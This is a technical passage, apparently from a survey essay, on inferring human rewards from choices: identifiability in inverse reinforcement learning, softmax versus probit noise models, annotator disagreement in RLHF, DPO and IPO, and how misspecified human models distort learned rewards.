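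r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here T gives the probability of each next state s′, γ is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards, and v can be any function of the state. Every choice of v gives a different reward but the same behaviour, because behaviour provides too few numbers to determine the reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state.

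Suppose the walker can take either a main road, which is always worth 0, or a lane that leads past a pond. At β = 5 she takes the lane on 73.1% of evenings, so lane and pond together are worth 0.2. She may enjoy the lane, at 0.2, and be indifferent to the pond, or she may be indifferent to the lane and enjoy the pond. She may even dislike the lane, at −1, and put up with it for a pond worth 1.2. If the council reroutes the lane past a car park worth 0 instead of the pond, she will take it on 73.1% of evenings under the first reward, 50% under the second and 0.7% under the third.

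Watching her after the change would answer the question. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two environments identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the environments differ enough, the reward stays the same and the learner knows β. Demonstrations from two people who have the same reward but discount the future at different rates can also identify it up to a constant. Cao and colleagues add that if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward.

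*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments. If the demonstrator always starts from the same place and has a known number of steps, her behaviour determines the total reward of every route up to a constant. We can work out the rewards of single steps only if the possible routes combine the steps in enough different ways. If every route that includes the lane also includes the pond, we can't tell from the totals how much of the reward comes from each.

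When chance alone determines the outcome, we can't infer the strength of a person's preferences from her choices. In a counterexample by Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, every action leads to a state picked uniformly at random, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. The demonstrator can't influence where she ends up, so she chooses her actions at random, just as she would if all the states were equally good.

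*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results beyond small finite problems to general spaces of states and actions. For fixed dynamics, it finds the same ambiguity in the reward, apart from changes to the reward in situations that never arise. Skalse and colleagues show that softmax over Q* leaves exactly the same ambiguity as causal entropy maximisation. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, both models also leave open how the reward is divided among the action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same.

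The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect which policies are optimal in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it can affect them greatly in a new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any average value to those actions. That extreme result requires rewards that depend on the next state, but the rerouted lane example shows that simpler rewards can mislead too.

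Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but makes predictions about new conditions unreliable. More varied demonstrations are a better remedy where researchers can get them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the conditions for each demonstration, for example by changing the friction of an object that a robot handles. In their experiments, choosing the most informative conditions took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. Their main results assume that the expert is optimal under entropy regularisation, with a known β and a reward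 that is linear in known features. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that optimum.

### Someone who is still learning what she likes

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares a softmax model of a person with one that assumes much less about her. In both, she acts, sees her reward and improves, while an observer sees only her actions and tries to infer the reward.

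The weaker assumption is that she has "no regret", meaning her average shortfall from the best fixed action goes to zero. Suppose the walker goes through the park every evening. She has no regret whether the park is worth 1 and the other routes nothing, or all three are worth a third. No predictor can be right in both cases, so its average error may never shrink, however many evenings it observes. It can still assign all the reward to the action she took last. A robot that follows this rule does almost as well as she does, since its total shortfall exceeds hers by at most 1.

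This impossibility is a worst-case result, and its proof uses the example of a person who never tries anything else. A person who explores for a while before settling on one option might reveal more. But the no-regret assumption doesn't require her to explore, so the predictor can't rely on her exploring.

The predictor estimates a softmax chooser's rewards by taking the log of each action's observed frequency and dividing by β. If the chooser's own reward estimates converge on the truth quickly enough, the average error of this method goes to zero. The proof also assumes that the predictor knows β and that the rewards add up to a known total, and it covers only errors made after the chooser has taken every action at least once. With several states, the bound applies to Q*, so the problem of separating the lane from the pond remains.

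The bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. Take the three routes from the opening example, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and suppose the walker already knows these rewards. At β = 1, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1, with 95% confidence, only after about half a million evenings. At β = 5, where she almost never takes the ring road, it requires nearly 30 million. These figures are far too pessimistic as forecasts. An ordinary standard-error calculation suggests that at β = 1 a thousand evenings would measure the gap between the park and the ring road to within about 0.09. The paper leaves open whether its bounds are tight, and it offers only conjectures about how well a predictor can reproduce a softmax learner's choice probabilities. Still, the direction of the effect is right, because the more reliably someone avoids an option, the harder it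 is to learn how bad she thinks it is.

### The curve supplies the magnitudes

In all these results, the learner knows in advance how the error rate depends on the gap. Skalse and colleagues say that their result for comparisons relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". If people chose the worse option 26.9% of the time whatever the gap, the learner could infer nothing about the strength of a preference from their errors. The learner can infer the gap from the choice frequency under any known link function that keeps rising with the gap, exponential or not, but different functions give different gaps for the same frequency.

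Suppose people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. Under the logistic curve with β = 1, the reward gaps are 1 and 4.6. Under the probit curve, they are 0.62 and 2.33. The two curves use different units, so only the ratio of the second gap to the first is comparable. It is 4.6 under the logistic curve and 3.8 under the probit curve.

Now a robot has to choose for these people between B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. With B's reward set to zero, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.6 = −0.12 under the logistic reward, so the robot picks B. Under the probit reward, inferred from the same data, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.03, so the robot takes it. The table adds two versions of the logistic curve in which a small share of answers is random.

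| Assumed curve | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Chance of A at which the gamble matches B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probit | 0.62 | 2.33 | 79.1% |
| Logistic (softmax) | 1.00 | 4.60 | 82.1% |
| Logistic, 1% random answers | 1.01 | 5.28 | 83.9% |
| Logistic, 2% random answers | 1.02 | infinite | 100% |

The difference between logistic and probit is modest and matters only for gambles near the threshold. The assumption about random answers matters much more. If 2% of answers are random, half of them favour C by chance, which accounts for all of C's wins. The best-fitting gap from B to C is then infinite, and the robot will refuse any gamble that might lead to C.

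Without an assumed curve, the two frequencies show only that B and C are further apart than A and B, because for any two gaps in that order, some increasing curve produces exactly 73.1% and 99%. Even that order can be inferred only if the same curve applies to both pairs.

Comparing more options helps, because if A beat B exactly as often as B beat C, the two gaps in value would be equal under every increasing curve. A researcher with many options could therefore find a series of equally spaced ones and use it to measure the curve. This takes a great deal of data where the curves differ most. In a direct comparison of A with C, the logistic curve predicts that C wins about once in 270 times, and the probit curve about once in 610. With 1% random answers added to the logistic curve, C would win about once in 150 times.

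Researchers can also learn magnitudes without relying on errors. Skalse and colleagues point out that flawless choices between gambles determine rewards up to their scale and the usual ambiguity about where along a route the reward falls. One could ask people directly what chance of A would make them give up B, the number in the last column of the table. Cao and colleagues cite similar results for flawless demonstrators in several well-chosen environments. Gambles require their own assumption, that people value a gamble at its average reward. But asking people about gambles makes sense if the robot will have to take risks on their behalf.

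### Difficulty, inattention and disagreement

In RLHF, at least three things besides the strength of a preference change how often people err.

People also err more often when options are hard to compare, even if they care a lot about the difference. If annotators pick a sound long proof over a flawed one 55% of the time, and the friendlier of two correct answers 73.1% of the time, the log odds are 0.2 and 1. A softmax model fitted to these choices would therefore assign five times as large a reward difference to friendliness as to validity, even if the annotators chose the flawed proof only because they missed the error. This is much less of a problem when modeling someone who walks home and knows all the routes, because the routes are easy for them to compare.

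Inattention distorts estimates of strong preferences most, as the random answers in the table show. If 2% of answers are random and the learner doesn't account for this, it can't infer a gap above about 4.6, however much worse one option is. It will then treat a rude answer and a lethal one as almost equally bad if people reject both nearly every time.

Disagreement between annotators can look like error even when nobody errs. Suppose 73.1% of annotators always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Their pooled answers match those of a single person who mildly prefers A, although none of the annotators has a mild preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), use the term "hidden context" for influences on human feedback that the data don't record, such as differences in annotators' tastes.

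When people disagree, the pooled choice frequency mostly reflects how many people prefer each option, rather than how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 90% of users slightly prefer a recipe with nuts, by 1, and 10% are allergic and prefer the version without nuts by 50. Even if every user chooses by softmax with β = 1, the recipe with nuts wins 65.8% of comparisons, and the learner gives it a reward 0.65 higher. Averaged across users, however, the version without nuts is better by 4.1. The allergic users' choices can't show how strong their preference is, because a much weaker preference would also lead them to choose that version almost every time. The learner therefore gets the order wrong as well as the magnitude, at least for a designer who wants to serve the average user. If the learner knew who had an allergy, it could avoid this problem by fitting separate rewards for the two groups.

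Asking each annotator the same question twice would show how much of the variation is disagreement between annotators. If everyone chose A with probability 73.1%, independently each time, 60.7% of annotators would give the same answer twice. If the variation came entirely from stable differences in taste, all of them would. Repetition doesn't detect errors people make consistently, such as missing the same flaw in a proof. Response times could help identify careless answers, but a slow answer might mean the options are close in value or the texts are long. Asking people to rate how much better one answer is measures strength of preference more directly, although two people may mean different things by "much better".

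### Whether usefulness is evidence

If softmax accurately described human choice, a learner could infer the strength of people's preferences from data that developers already collect. That would be useful, but it is no reason to believe softmax is accurate, just as historians shouldn't assume that handwriting changed at a constant rate because it would let them date every document precisely.

It isn't really an inferential reason either, because the inferred magnitudes are only as good as the assumed curve.

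A good fit to behaviour in a single environment doesn't support the model, because the fit is guaranteed. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward of (1/β) log π(a|s), which reproduces any behaviour in which every action has some probability. Rawat and Rust make the same point about what they call a trivial estimator. Evidence for the model has to come from predictions that could fail. If no single reward fits a person's behaviour in two environments, either the model is wrong about her or her reward has changed. A researcher with comparison data could infer the reward gaps from one set of pairs and use them to predict the answers to new pairs, or which gambles the same people accept. If the predictions were accurate, the researcher would have a descriptive reason to trust the size of the gaps, at least for similar people and questions.

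## Differentiability and tractable inference

Some researchers say they use the softmax choice model partly because it simplifies calculation. This was one of Ramachandran and Amir's reasons for choosing the exponential. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) calls the model "convenient for IRL, because its likelihood is differentiable". This convenience matters when a learner must consider every route through a city, but much less when it compares two answers, as is usual in RLHF.

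In both papers, the authors argue for some noisy model before they appeal to convenience. Ramachandran and Amir first assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, which lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions. Levine and colleagues start from the fact that people rarely demonstrate a task optimally. They also justify softmax by claiming that a complete record of someone's action probabilities determines her reward. This claim needs qualifying because, if rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, Cao and colleagues' formula leaves one unknown per state.

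### The gradient for whole routes

Suppose a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the person chooses by softmax over whole routes. Writing f(ζ) for the features of route ζ and θ for the weights, with β absorbed into θ, the log probability of an observed route is

log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ).

Here Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ′)) over all routes ζ′. Differentiating log Z gives the average features that the model expects, so for a set of demonstrations

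gradient = (observed average features) − (expected average features).

The walker's routes have 10, 5 and 0 minutes of greenery, and she averages 7. With a weight of zero on greenery, the model's average is 5 minutes, so the gradient is 2 and the learner raises the weight. At a weight of 0.128, the model's average is 7 minutes, so the gradient is zero and the learner stops. This feature matching guarantees performance equal to the demonstrator's.

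The second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the variance of the features, which is never positive, so the log-likelihood is concave and an optimiser cannot get stuck on a false peak. The variance also helps set the step size. At a weight of zero, the gradient is 2 and the variance is 16.7. Dividing the first by the second gives a weight of 0.12, which is close to the maximum-likelihood weight after one step.

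Perfect choice offers no such guidance. If the walker takes the park rather than the main road, the likelihood is 0 for every negative weight and 1 for every positive one. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it doesn't tell an optimiser which way to go. (Linear programming and margin methods can still fit such data, so a missing gradient doesn't make the problem intractable.)

### False peaks under softmax over Q*

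Softmax over Q* has a useful gradient, but its log-likelihood can have several peaks. Suppose the walker can take a flat road home for a reward of 0, or a track to a junction where she can climb a hill for a reward of w or descend into a valley for a reward of −w. On ten walks she always takes the track, then climbs six times and descends four times.

With β = 1, softmax over Q* assigns the track a value of |w|, because it assumes that she will take the better path at the junction. The log-likelihood has its highest peak at w = 0.62 and a lower one at −0.24, with a dip at 0. An optimiser that starts from a negative w will converge to the lower peak, which implies that she dislikes climbing. For the same ten walks, the log-likelihood under softmax over whole routes has a single peak, at 0.30.

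The difficulty comes from the maximum over later choices inside Q*. Ramachandran and Amir note that the distribution over rewards in IRL typically has several peaks, so they use its mean instead of its highest point. They prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward.

Concavity also depends on linear rewards. Levine and colleagues use the gradient to learn non-linear rewards, and report that their likelihood generally loses this property once they also learn how much each feature matters. They therefore restart the optimiser from random points to reduce the risk of a poor solution. With 16 or more demonstrations on 32-by-32 grids scattered with coloured objects, their method consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, while a linear maximum-entropy method did worse. This is good evidence that the gradient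 is useful, but little evidence about people, because the researchers sampled many of their demonstrations from the softmax model itself.

Another drawback of a concave log-likelihood is that it can't cap the penalty for a blunder, as a model that assumes some answers are random does. This is because any concave function that isn't constant falls without limit in at least one direction. The drawback hardly matters for neural networks, since the log-likelihood already isn't concave in the network's parameters.

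### Adding up routes without listing them

The gradient requires the expected features, which Ziebart and colleagues compute without listing every route. A backward pass adds up exponentiated rewards from the destination, and a forward pass calculates the expected number of visits to each place under the model.

Suppose the walker can take the main road home, for a reward of 0.8, or enter the park, for 0.5. Inside the park she can follow the pond path, for another 0.5, or the meadow path, for another 0.3. With β = 1, the backward pass gives home a total of 1 and then computes

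- inside the park: exp(0.5) + exp(0.3) = 1.65 + 1.35 = 3.00;
- at the start: exp(0.8) + exp(0.5) × 3.00 = 2.23 + 4.94 = 7.17.

Listing the three routes gives the same total, exp(0.8) + exp(1) + exp(0.8) = 7.17. The probability of each turn is its share divided by the total at its junction, so she enters the park with probability 4.94/7.17, or 69%, and then takes the pond path with probability 1.65/3.00, or 55%. The forward pass multiplies these probabilities from the start, giving 38% for the pond path and 31% each for the meadow path and the main road. Multiplying the resulting probabilities by the features of each stretch gives the expected features.

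The saving grows quickly with the length of the journey. With 20 junctions in a row and two ways from each to the next, there are 1,048,576 routes, but the backward pass handles only 40 turns.

The method works because exp(0.5 + 0.3) equals exp(0.5) × exp(0.3), which lets the learner factor out the step that two routes share. Among smooth increasing curves, only exponentials turn sums into products, the same property that produced the exponential in Luce's argument. If a route's weight were some other function of its total reward, the learner couldn't factor the sum over routes this way. For long demonstrations in a known network, softmax over routes therefore has a computational advantage over a probit model of whole routes.

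Ziebart and colleagues point out that loops can make the partition function infinite even when every state has a negative reward. Suppose there are two ways round a block, each with a reward of −0.5. Each extra lap then multiplies the combined weight of the possible routes by 2 × exp(−0.5), or about 1.21, so longer routes dominate and the sum diverges. Their algorithm stops after a large fixed number of steps.

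### Chance, and spaces too large to sum

Those calculations assume that each action has a known result. When results are random, Ziebart and colleagues imagine fixing the outcome of every chance event in advance, which leaves a deterministic problem with its own partition function. Averaging over all possible sets of outcomes is generally intractable, so they assume that chance has little effect on behaviour and that all these partition functions are equal. A route's weight is then its exponentiated reward multiplied by the probability of the chance outcomes along it.

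Gleave and Toyer give an example in which this fails badly. A safe path always leads to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut leads there half the time and otherwise to a disaster worth −100. With β = 1 and no discounting, the weights are 2.72 for the safe path, 1.36 for a successful shortcut and practically zero for a disaster. The model therefore predicts that the person takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost always reaches the goal. But the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, and causal entropy maximisation, which uses this average, gives it a probability of about 10⁻²².

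The causal version also keeps the backward pass, in a form called soft value iteration:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′), and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

Gleave and Toyer show that the average log-likelihood equals the demonstrator's average reward minus V at the start, if outcomes in the data match the true probabilities. With linear rewards, V is convex, because averaging and taking the log of a sum of exponentials both preserve convexity. The log-likelihood is therefore concave even when outcomes are random. With few demonstrations this is only approximate, since the outcomes in a small sample may be unrepresentative.

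Neither version helps much with a robot arm, because no program can tabulate all its possible movements. According to Gleave and Toyer, computing the partition function is then as hard as solving a reinforcement learning problem, and the learner would have to repeat the computation after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning instead estimates the partition function by drawing trajectories from a convenient distribution q and averaging exp(r)/q.

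The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. For the three original routes, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and β = 5, the partition function is 204.0. If q gives each route a probability of one third, a single draw gives an estimate of 445, 164 or 3. These average to the correct value, but any one of them may be far off. If q equals the softmax probabilities, every draw gives exactly 204.0, but computing those probabilities requires already knowing the partition function. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between updating the reward and training q to score well on it, with a bonus for randomness.

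Gleave and Toyer report that the method needed several other techniques to work, including mixing approximate demonstrations into q. Sampling can also miss movements that the exact sum would include. If q never produces some kind of movement, the estimated gradient doesn't directly lower that movement's reward, and a robot that later optimises the reward may find that movement.

A later method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, which avoids estimating the partition function. Gleave and Toyer say that the method has worked on simulated control tasks and some Atari games, although many of its theoretical guarantees cover only deterministic environments. At this scale, researchers can only approximate the exact gradient that made the softmax model attractive.

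### Ratios in Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir infer a distribution over rewards using Bayes' rule, which divides by the total probability of the choices under every possible reward. This total is hard to compute, so their sampler avoids it by moving between neighbouring reward functions on a grid. If the neighbour it considers is more probable, it always moves there. If the neighbour is, for example, 0.3 times as probable, it moves there with probability 0.3. The total is the same for both rewards, so it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities.

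This trick works with any likelihood, so it is not a reason to prefer softmax. It also does not cancel the partition function that normalises the action probabilities, because that function changes with the reward. Suppose one candidate reward assigns 1 to the park and 0.8 to the main road, and another assigns them 2 and 5. With β = 1, the park has a probability of 55% under the first and 4.7% under the second, so an evening in the park favours the first by about 12 to 1. A sampler that compared only the exponentials, exp(1) and exp(2), would favour the second by 2.7 to 1.

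With a few actions per state, this normaliser is quick to compute, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant and leave it out of their proof that the sampler converges quickly. The proof also limits rewards to a size that shrinks in proportion to the number of states. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy, so they consider this limit harmless, but with β fixed, smaller rewards make choices more random. In the proof, all the observed choices together can change the log probability of a reward by at most a constant, so the guarantee applies only when the evidence is weak. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

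### From comparisons to direct preference optimisation

For two answers, the partition function has two terms and nobody needs a clever way to add them. If an annotator prefers a to b, the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

L = −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function.

The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the reward difference is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Training therefore pushes the two rewards apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.1 if the model gave that choice a probability of 90%, and 0.9 if it gave only 10%. The probit curve penalises very unlikely choices more heavily, and its gradient has no upper limit. The logistic curve has the modest advantage that its gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

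The logistic and probit curves are otherwise about equally convenient. Both are smooth, and both give a concave log-likelihood when rewards are linear. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, present the probit model alongside the logistic one as an alternative assumption about annotators' biases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

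A large partition function does appear in the next stage of RLHF, when developers train the language model. They usually reward high-scoring replies but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If τ sets the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the original model, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

This is also a softmax, but it follows from the penalty developers chose and is not a model of annotators. Here Z sums over every possible reply to the prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ replies of 100 tokens, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) describes computing Z exactly as often infeasible.

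Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the model without computing Z. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z.

Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it disappears when one subtracts their rewards:

r(a) − r(b) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − τ log(π(b)/π₀(b)).

Putting this difference into the logistic loss gives a loss that developers can minimise by training the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it did at least as well as existing methods, including standard RLHF.

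Z cancels in the subtraction, before the link function is applied, so the cancellation doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Replacing σ with the normal CDF would give a probit version, also without Z. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) carries out the same cancellation without assuming a logistic link.

Direct preference optimisation needs the exponential in the policy, the assumption that choices depend only on the reward difference, and pairs of replies to the same prompt. If people rate single replies instead, the policy's normalising constant Z doesn't cancel and the learner has to estimate it, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains. The method is therefore a good reason to collect paired comparisons, but not a reason to think that annotators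 choose by softmax.

### Unanimous preferences

The logistic loss is easy to minimise, but when everyone prefers a to b, the best-fitting gap in reward between them is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives b zero probability, however strong the penalty for diverging from the original model.

Small samples are often unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer a, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. Sun and colleagues note that in reward modelling a given answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the data nearly always look unanimous.

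Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation, which maximises the probability that a reply beats a randomly drawn alternative, subject to the usual penalty. Let h be the log of how much training has raised the preferred reply's odds against the rejected one. The loss for each comparison is then

(h − 1/(2τ))².

This gives h a finite target even when everyone agrees. The table shows the odds each method targets when τ = 0.5, there are only two replies, and the original model assigns them equal probability.

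| Share of people who prefer a | Direct preference optimisation | Identity preference optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.25 to 1 | 1.22 to 1 |
| 80% | 16 to 1 | 1.82 to 1 |
| 99% | 9,801 to 1 | 2.66 to 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.72 to 1 |

Probit would not solve the problem because, like any smooth link with full support, it reaches a choice probability of 100% only at an infinite reward gap. Identity preference optimisation avoids this by working with the probability of winning instead of inferring a reward gap. But that probability depends on which alternatives people see, so an answer can score better just because its competitors are worse. The researchers also tested the method only on simple illustrative problems with a few actions.

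Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is less affected than direct preference optimisation because its reward model never fits the data perfectly. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gaps between rewards finite. Direct preference optimisation skips that stage and so lacks this protection. If so, the imperfect fit partly explains why the softmax model works in practice.

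More recent theory supports the criticism and adds a limit that better optimisation can't remove. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can assign any number to any pair of answers. The logistic loss leads this learner to the true log odds, which are infinite when preferences are unanimous. The paper also shows that a loss close to the minimum implies a nearly correct ordering. If the average loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, the share of comparisons predicted correctly is within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

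Direct preference optimisation gives each answer a single score, so it can't set the probability for each pair of answers independently. Under the logistic curve, if it predicts that annotators prefer answer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time, it must also predict that they prefer A to C 88.1% of the time. If annotators actually prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no scores fit all three comparisons, even though the preferences have a consistent order. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove this kind of error. With a different link function, the first two probabilities would still determine the third, but its value would be different.

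They also point out that correct ordering doesn't guarantee better replies. The loss raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, but both replies can become less likely. Suppose the original model gives each of two replies a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred reply to 4% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred reply is now four times as likely as the rejected one, but the model produces it less often than before, and the other 15% has gone to replies that nobody compared.

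### When the order of rewards is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether developers need calibrated probabilities. Developers often use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from a set of, say, 16 generated answers. Doubling all the scores, cubing them or applying any other increasing function does not change which answer is picked, so for this use the reward model only has to put the answers in the right order.

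"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" proposes training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins its comparison, from that answer alone, and using the classifier's output as the score. The classifier can be a decision tree, which has no gradient. The paper concludes from more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets that the method is an effective alternative to the Bradley–Terry model.

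Their theory requires only that annotators make fewer mistakes as the reward gap grows, and doesn't specify the curve. But the guarantee applies only if the learned ordering agrees with more than 85% of the labels. In the least noisy of their worked examples, annotators label 84.3% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect ordering would not meet this condition. The experiments support the classifier better than the theorem does.

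Knowing the order of the rewards is also not enough for RLHF with a penalty. Suppose the original model gives equal probability to three replies with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and τ is 1. The best policy produces the middle reply 24% of the time. If the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the middle reply's share falls to 0.01%. Developers who train a model this way need accurate gaps between rewards, which requires the right link function.

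### Which conveniences require softmax

The table separates the conveniences that depend on softmax from those that other models share.

| Convenience | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| A gradient for fitting the reward | Any smooth link function |
| A concave log-likelihood for pairs, with linear rewards | Logistic, probit and some other links, but none that caps the penalty for a blunder |
| A gradient equal to observed minus expected features | Softmax with linear rewards |
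| A simple formula for many options | Softmax and a few relatives, such as nested logit |
| Summing over whole routes with a backward pass | The exponential of a reward that adds up over steps |
| Cancelling the total probability of the data in Bayesian IRL | Any likelihood |
| Removing the partition function in direct preference optimisation | Any link that depends on the reward difference, with paired replies and a Kullback–Leibler penalty |

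The advantages specific to softmax mostly apply to choices among many options, especially whole routes. They were valuable for predicting taxi drivers' paths through a network of 300,000 road segments. An RLHF developer who fits a neural network to pairwise comparisons gets almost none of them, because there are only two options and the log-likelihood isn't concave in the network's parameters even with softmax. Replacing the logistic curve with probit, or adding a small chance of random answers, would change one line of the loss function and take practically no extra computing time. Models in which people plan badly can take much more, because the learner may have to simulate the faulty planning for every reward it considers.

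## What happens to the learned reward when the choice model is wrong

Many researchers who know that the softmax choice model is false could still defend it as a practical way to infer rewards. This defence assumes that people depart from the model only slightly, that slight departures cause slight errors in the learned reward, and that slight errors in the reward lead to acceptable behaviour. Each assumption holds only under some conditions.

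### A short-sighted walker

Suppose the main road begins with shop windows that the walker values at 0.4, and the rest of it is worth 0. The park begins with a dull stretch worth 0 and ends at a pond worth 1, so the park is better by 0.6 over the whole walk. But the walker is short-sighted and compares only the first stretches, 0 for the park and 0.4 for the main road. With β = 5, she takes the main road on 88.1% of evenings.

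A learner assumes that she weighs up the whole walk and sometimes makes mistakes. It is given β and the value of the shop windows, and has to infer p, the value of the pond. Under softmax, the log odds of her taking the main road are 5 × (0.4 − p). The observed log odds are 2, so the learner infers that p is 0, meaning that she doesn't care about the pond.

More data make the learner more certain of the wrong value. The standard error of its estimate falls from about 0.06 after 100 evenings to about 0.006 after 10,000, but the estimate is still wrong by 1. If she were far-sighted and merely noisy, she would take the main road on 4.7% of evenings. Those mistakes wouldn't bias the estimate in the long run, because over many evenings they occur at the rate the model expects. Short-sightedness pushes every choice in the same direction, so averaging over more evenings can't remove the error.

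Changing β doesn't help either. For any positive β, the learner infers p = 0.4 − 2/β, which is below 0.4, so it ranks the pond below the shop windows.

### Judging the size of the error

Testing the first premise means comparing people's choices with what the model predicts from their true reward. In this example, the model predicts 4.7% from the walker's true reward, while her actual rate is 88.1%. The fitted model also predicts 88.1%, but this match doesn't support the premise, because the learned reward has absorbed her bias.

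Researchers can make that comparison only if they know what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people for their rewards doesn't solve the problem, since interpreting their reports also requires assumptions about their biases, so they studied simulated people. Researchers could instead assign people a goal in an experiment, but people's biases in pursuing it may differ from their biases in everyday life.

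Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ detectably from data generated by the standard models. This confirms that the models are false, but a detectable difference can still be small.

### When small model errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine the second premise in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the choice model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters.

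A theorem about continuous actions, such as steering angles, shows that a nearly correct choice model can still lead to a very inaccurate learned reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose choices are as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every reward, but whose true reward differs from the learned one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

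In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the parameter θ determines which end of the range has the higher reward. The learner sees one action, at 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the person's θ is actually close to 0, and people with such a θ overvalue actions in a tiny window around the observed one by a factor of a billion. If the window is narrow enough, this barely changes their overall choice probabilities.

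Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they are surely right, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed actions, and a person with it would almost never act inside such narrow windows. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every conceivable person, but it is weak evidence about ordinary people.

Their second theorem restores stability under two assumptions. The data must single out one true reward, and the log probability of each action must curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least some amount c, for both the person and the model. With unlimited data, the main idea is short. Let D be the average divergence at the true reward, over the situations the person encounters. The model's average log-likelihood there is D below the highest that any model could reach, so the best-fitting reward can beat the true one by at most D. A point at distance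 d from the peak lies at least cd²/2 below it, and therefore

d² ≤ 2D/c.

The bound applies to the squared distance, so reducing D by a factor of 100 reduces the guaranteed limit on the error only by a factor of 10. The bound is also weak when c is small, as it is for strong preferences. For example, with β = 1 and a divergence of about 0.01, if the true reward gap is 1, people might choose the better option 67% of the time instead of the 73.1% that softmax predicts, and the learner would infer a gap of 0.7. If the true gap is 5, they might choose it 97.9% of the time instead of 99.3%, and the learner would infer a gap of 3.8.

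The curvature condition can also fail for ordinary softmax over Q*. In a small grid example from Hong and colleagues, going up is best when the parameter is low or high, but not in between. The hill and valley at the end of the track, which gave the log-likelihood two peaks, violate the condition for the same reason.

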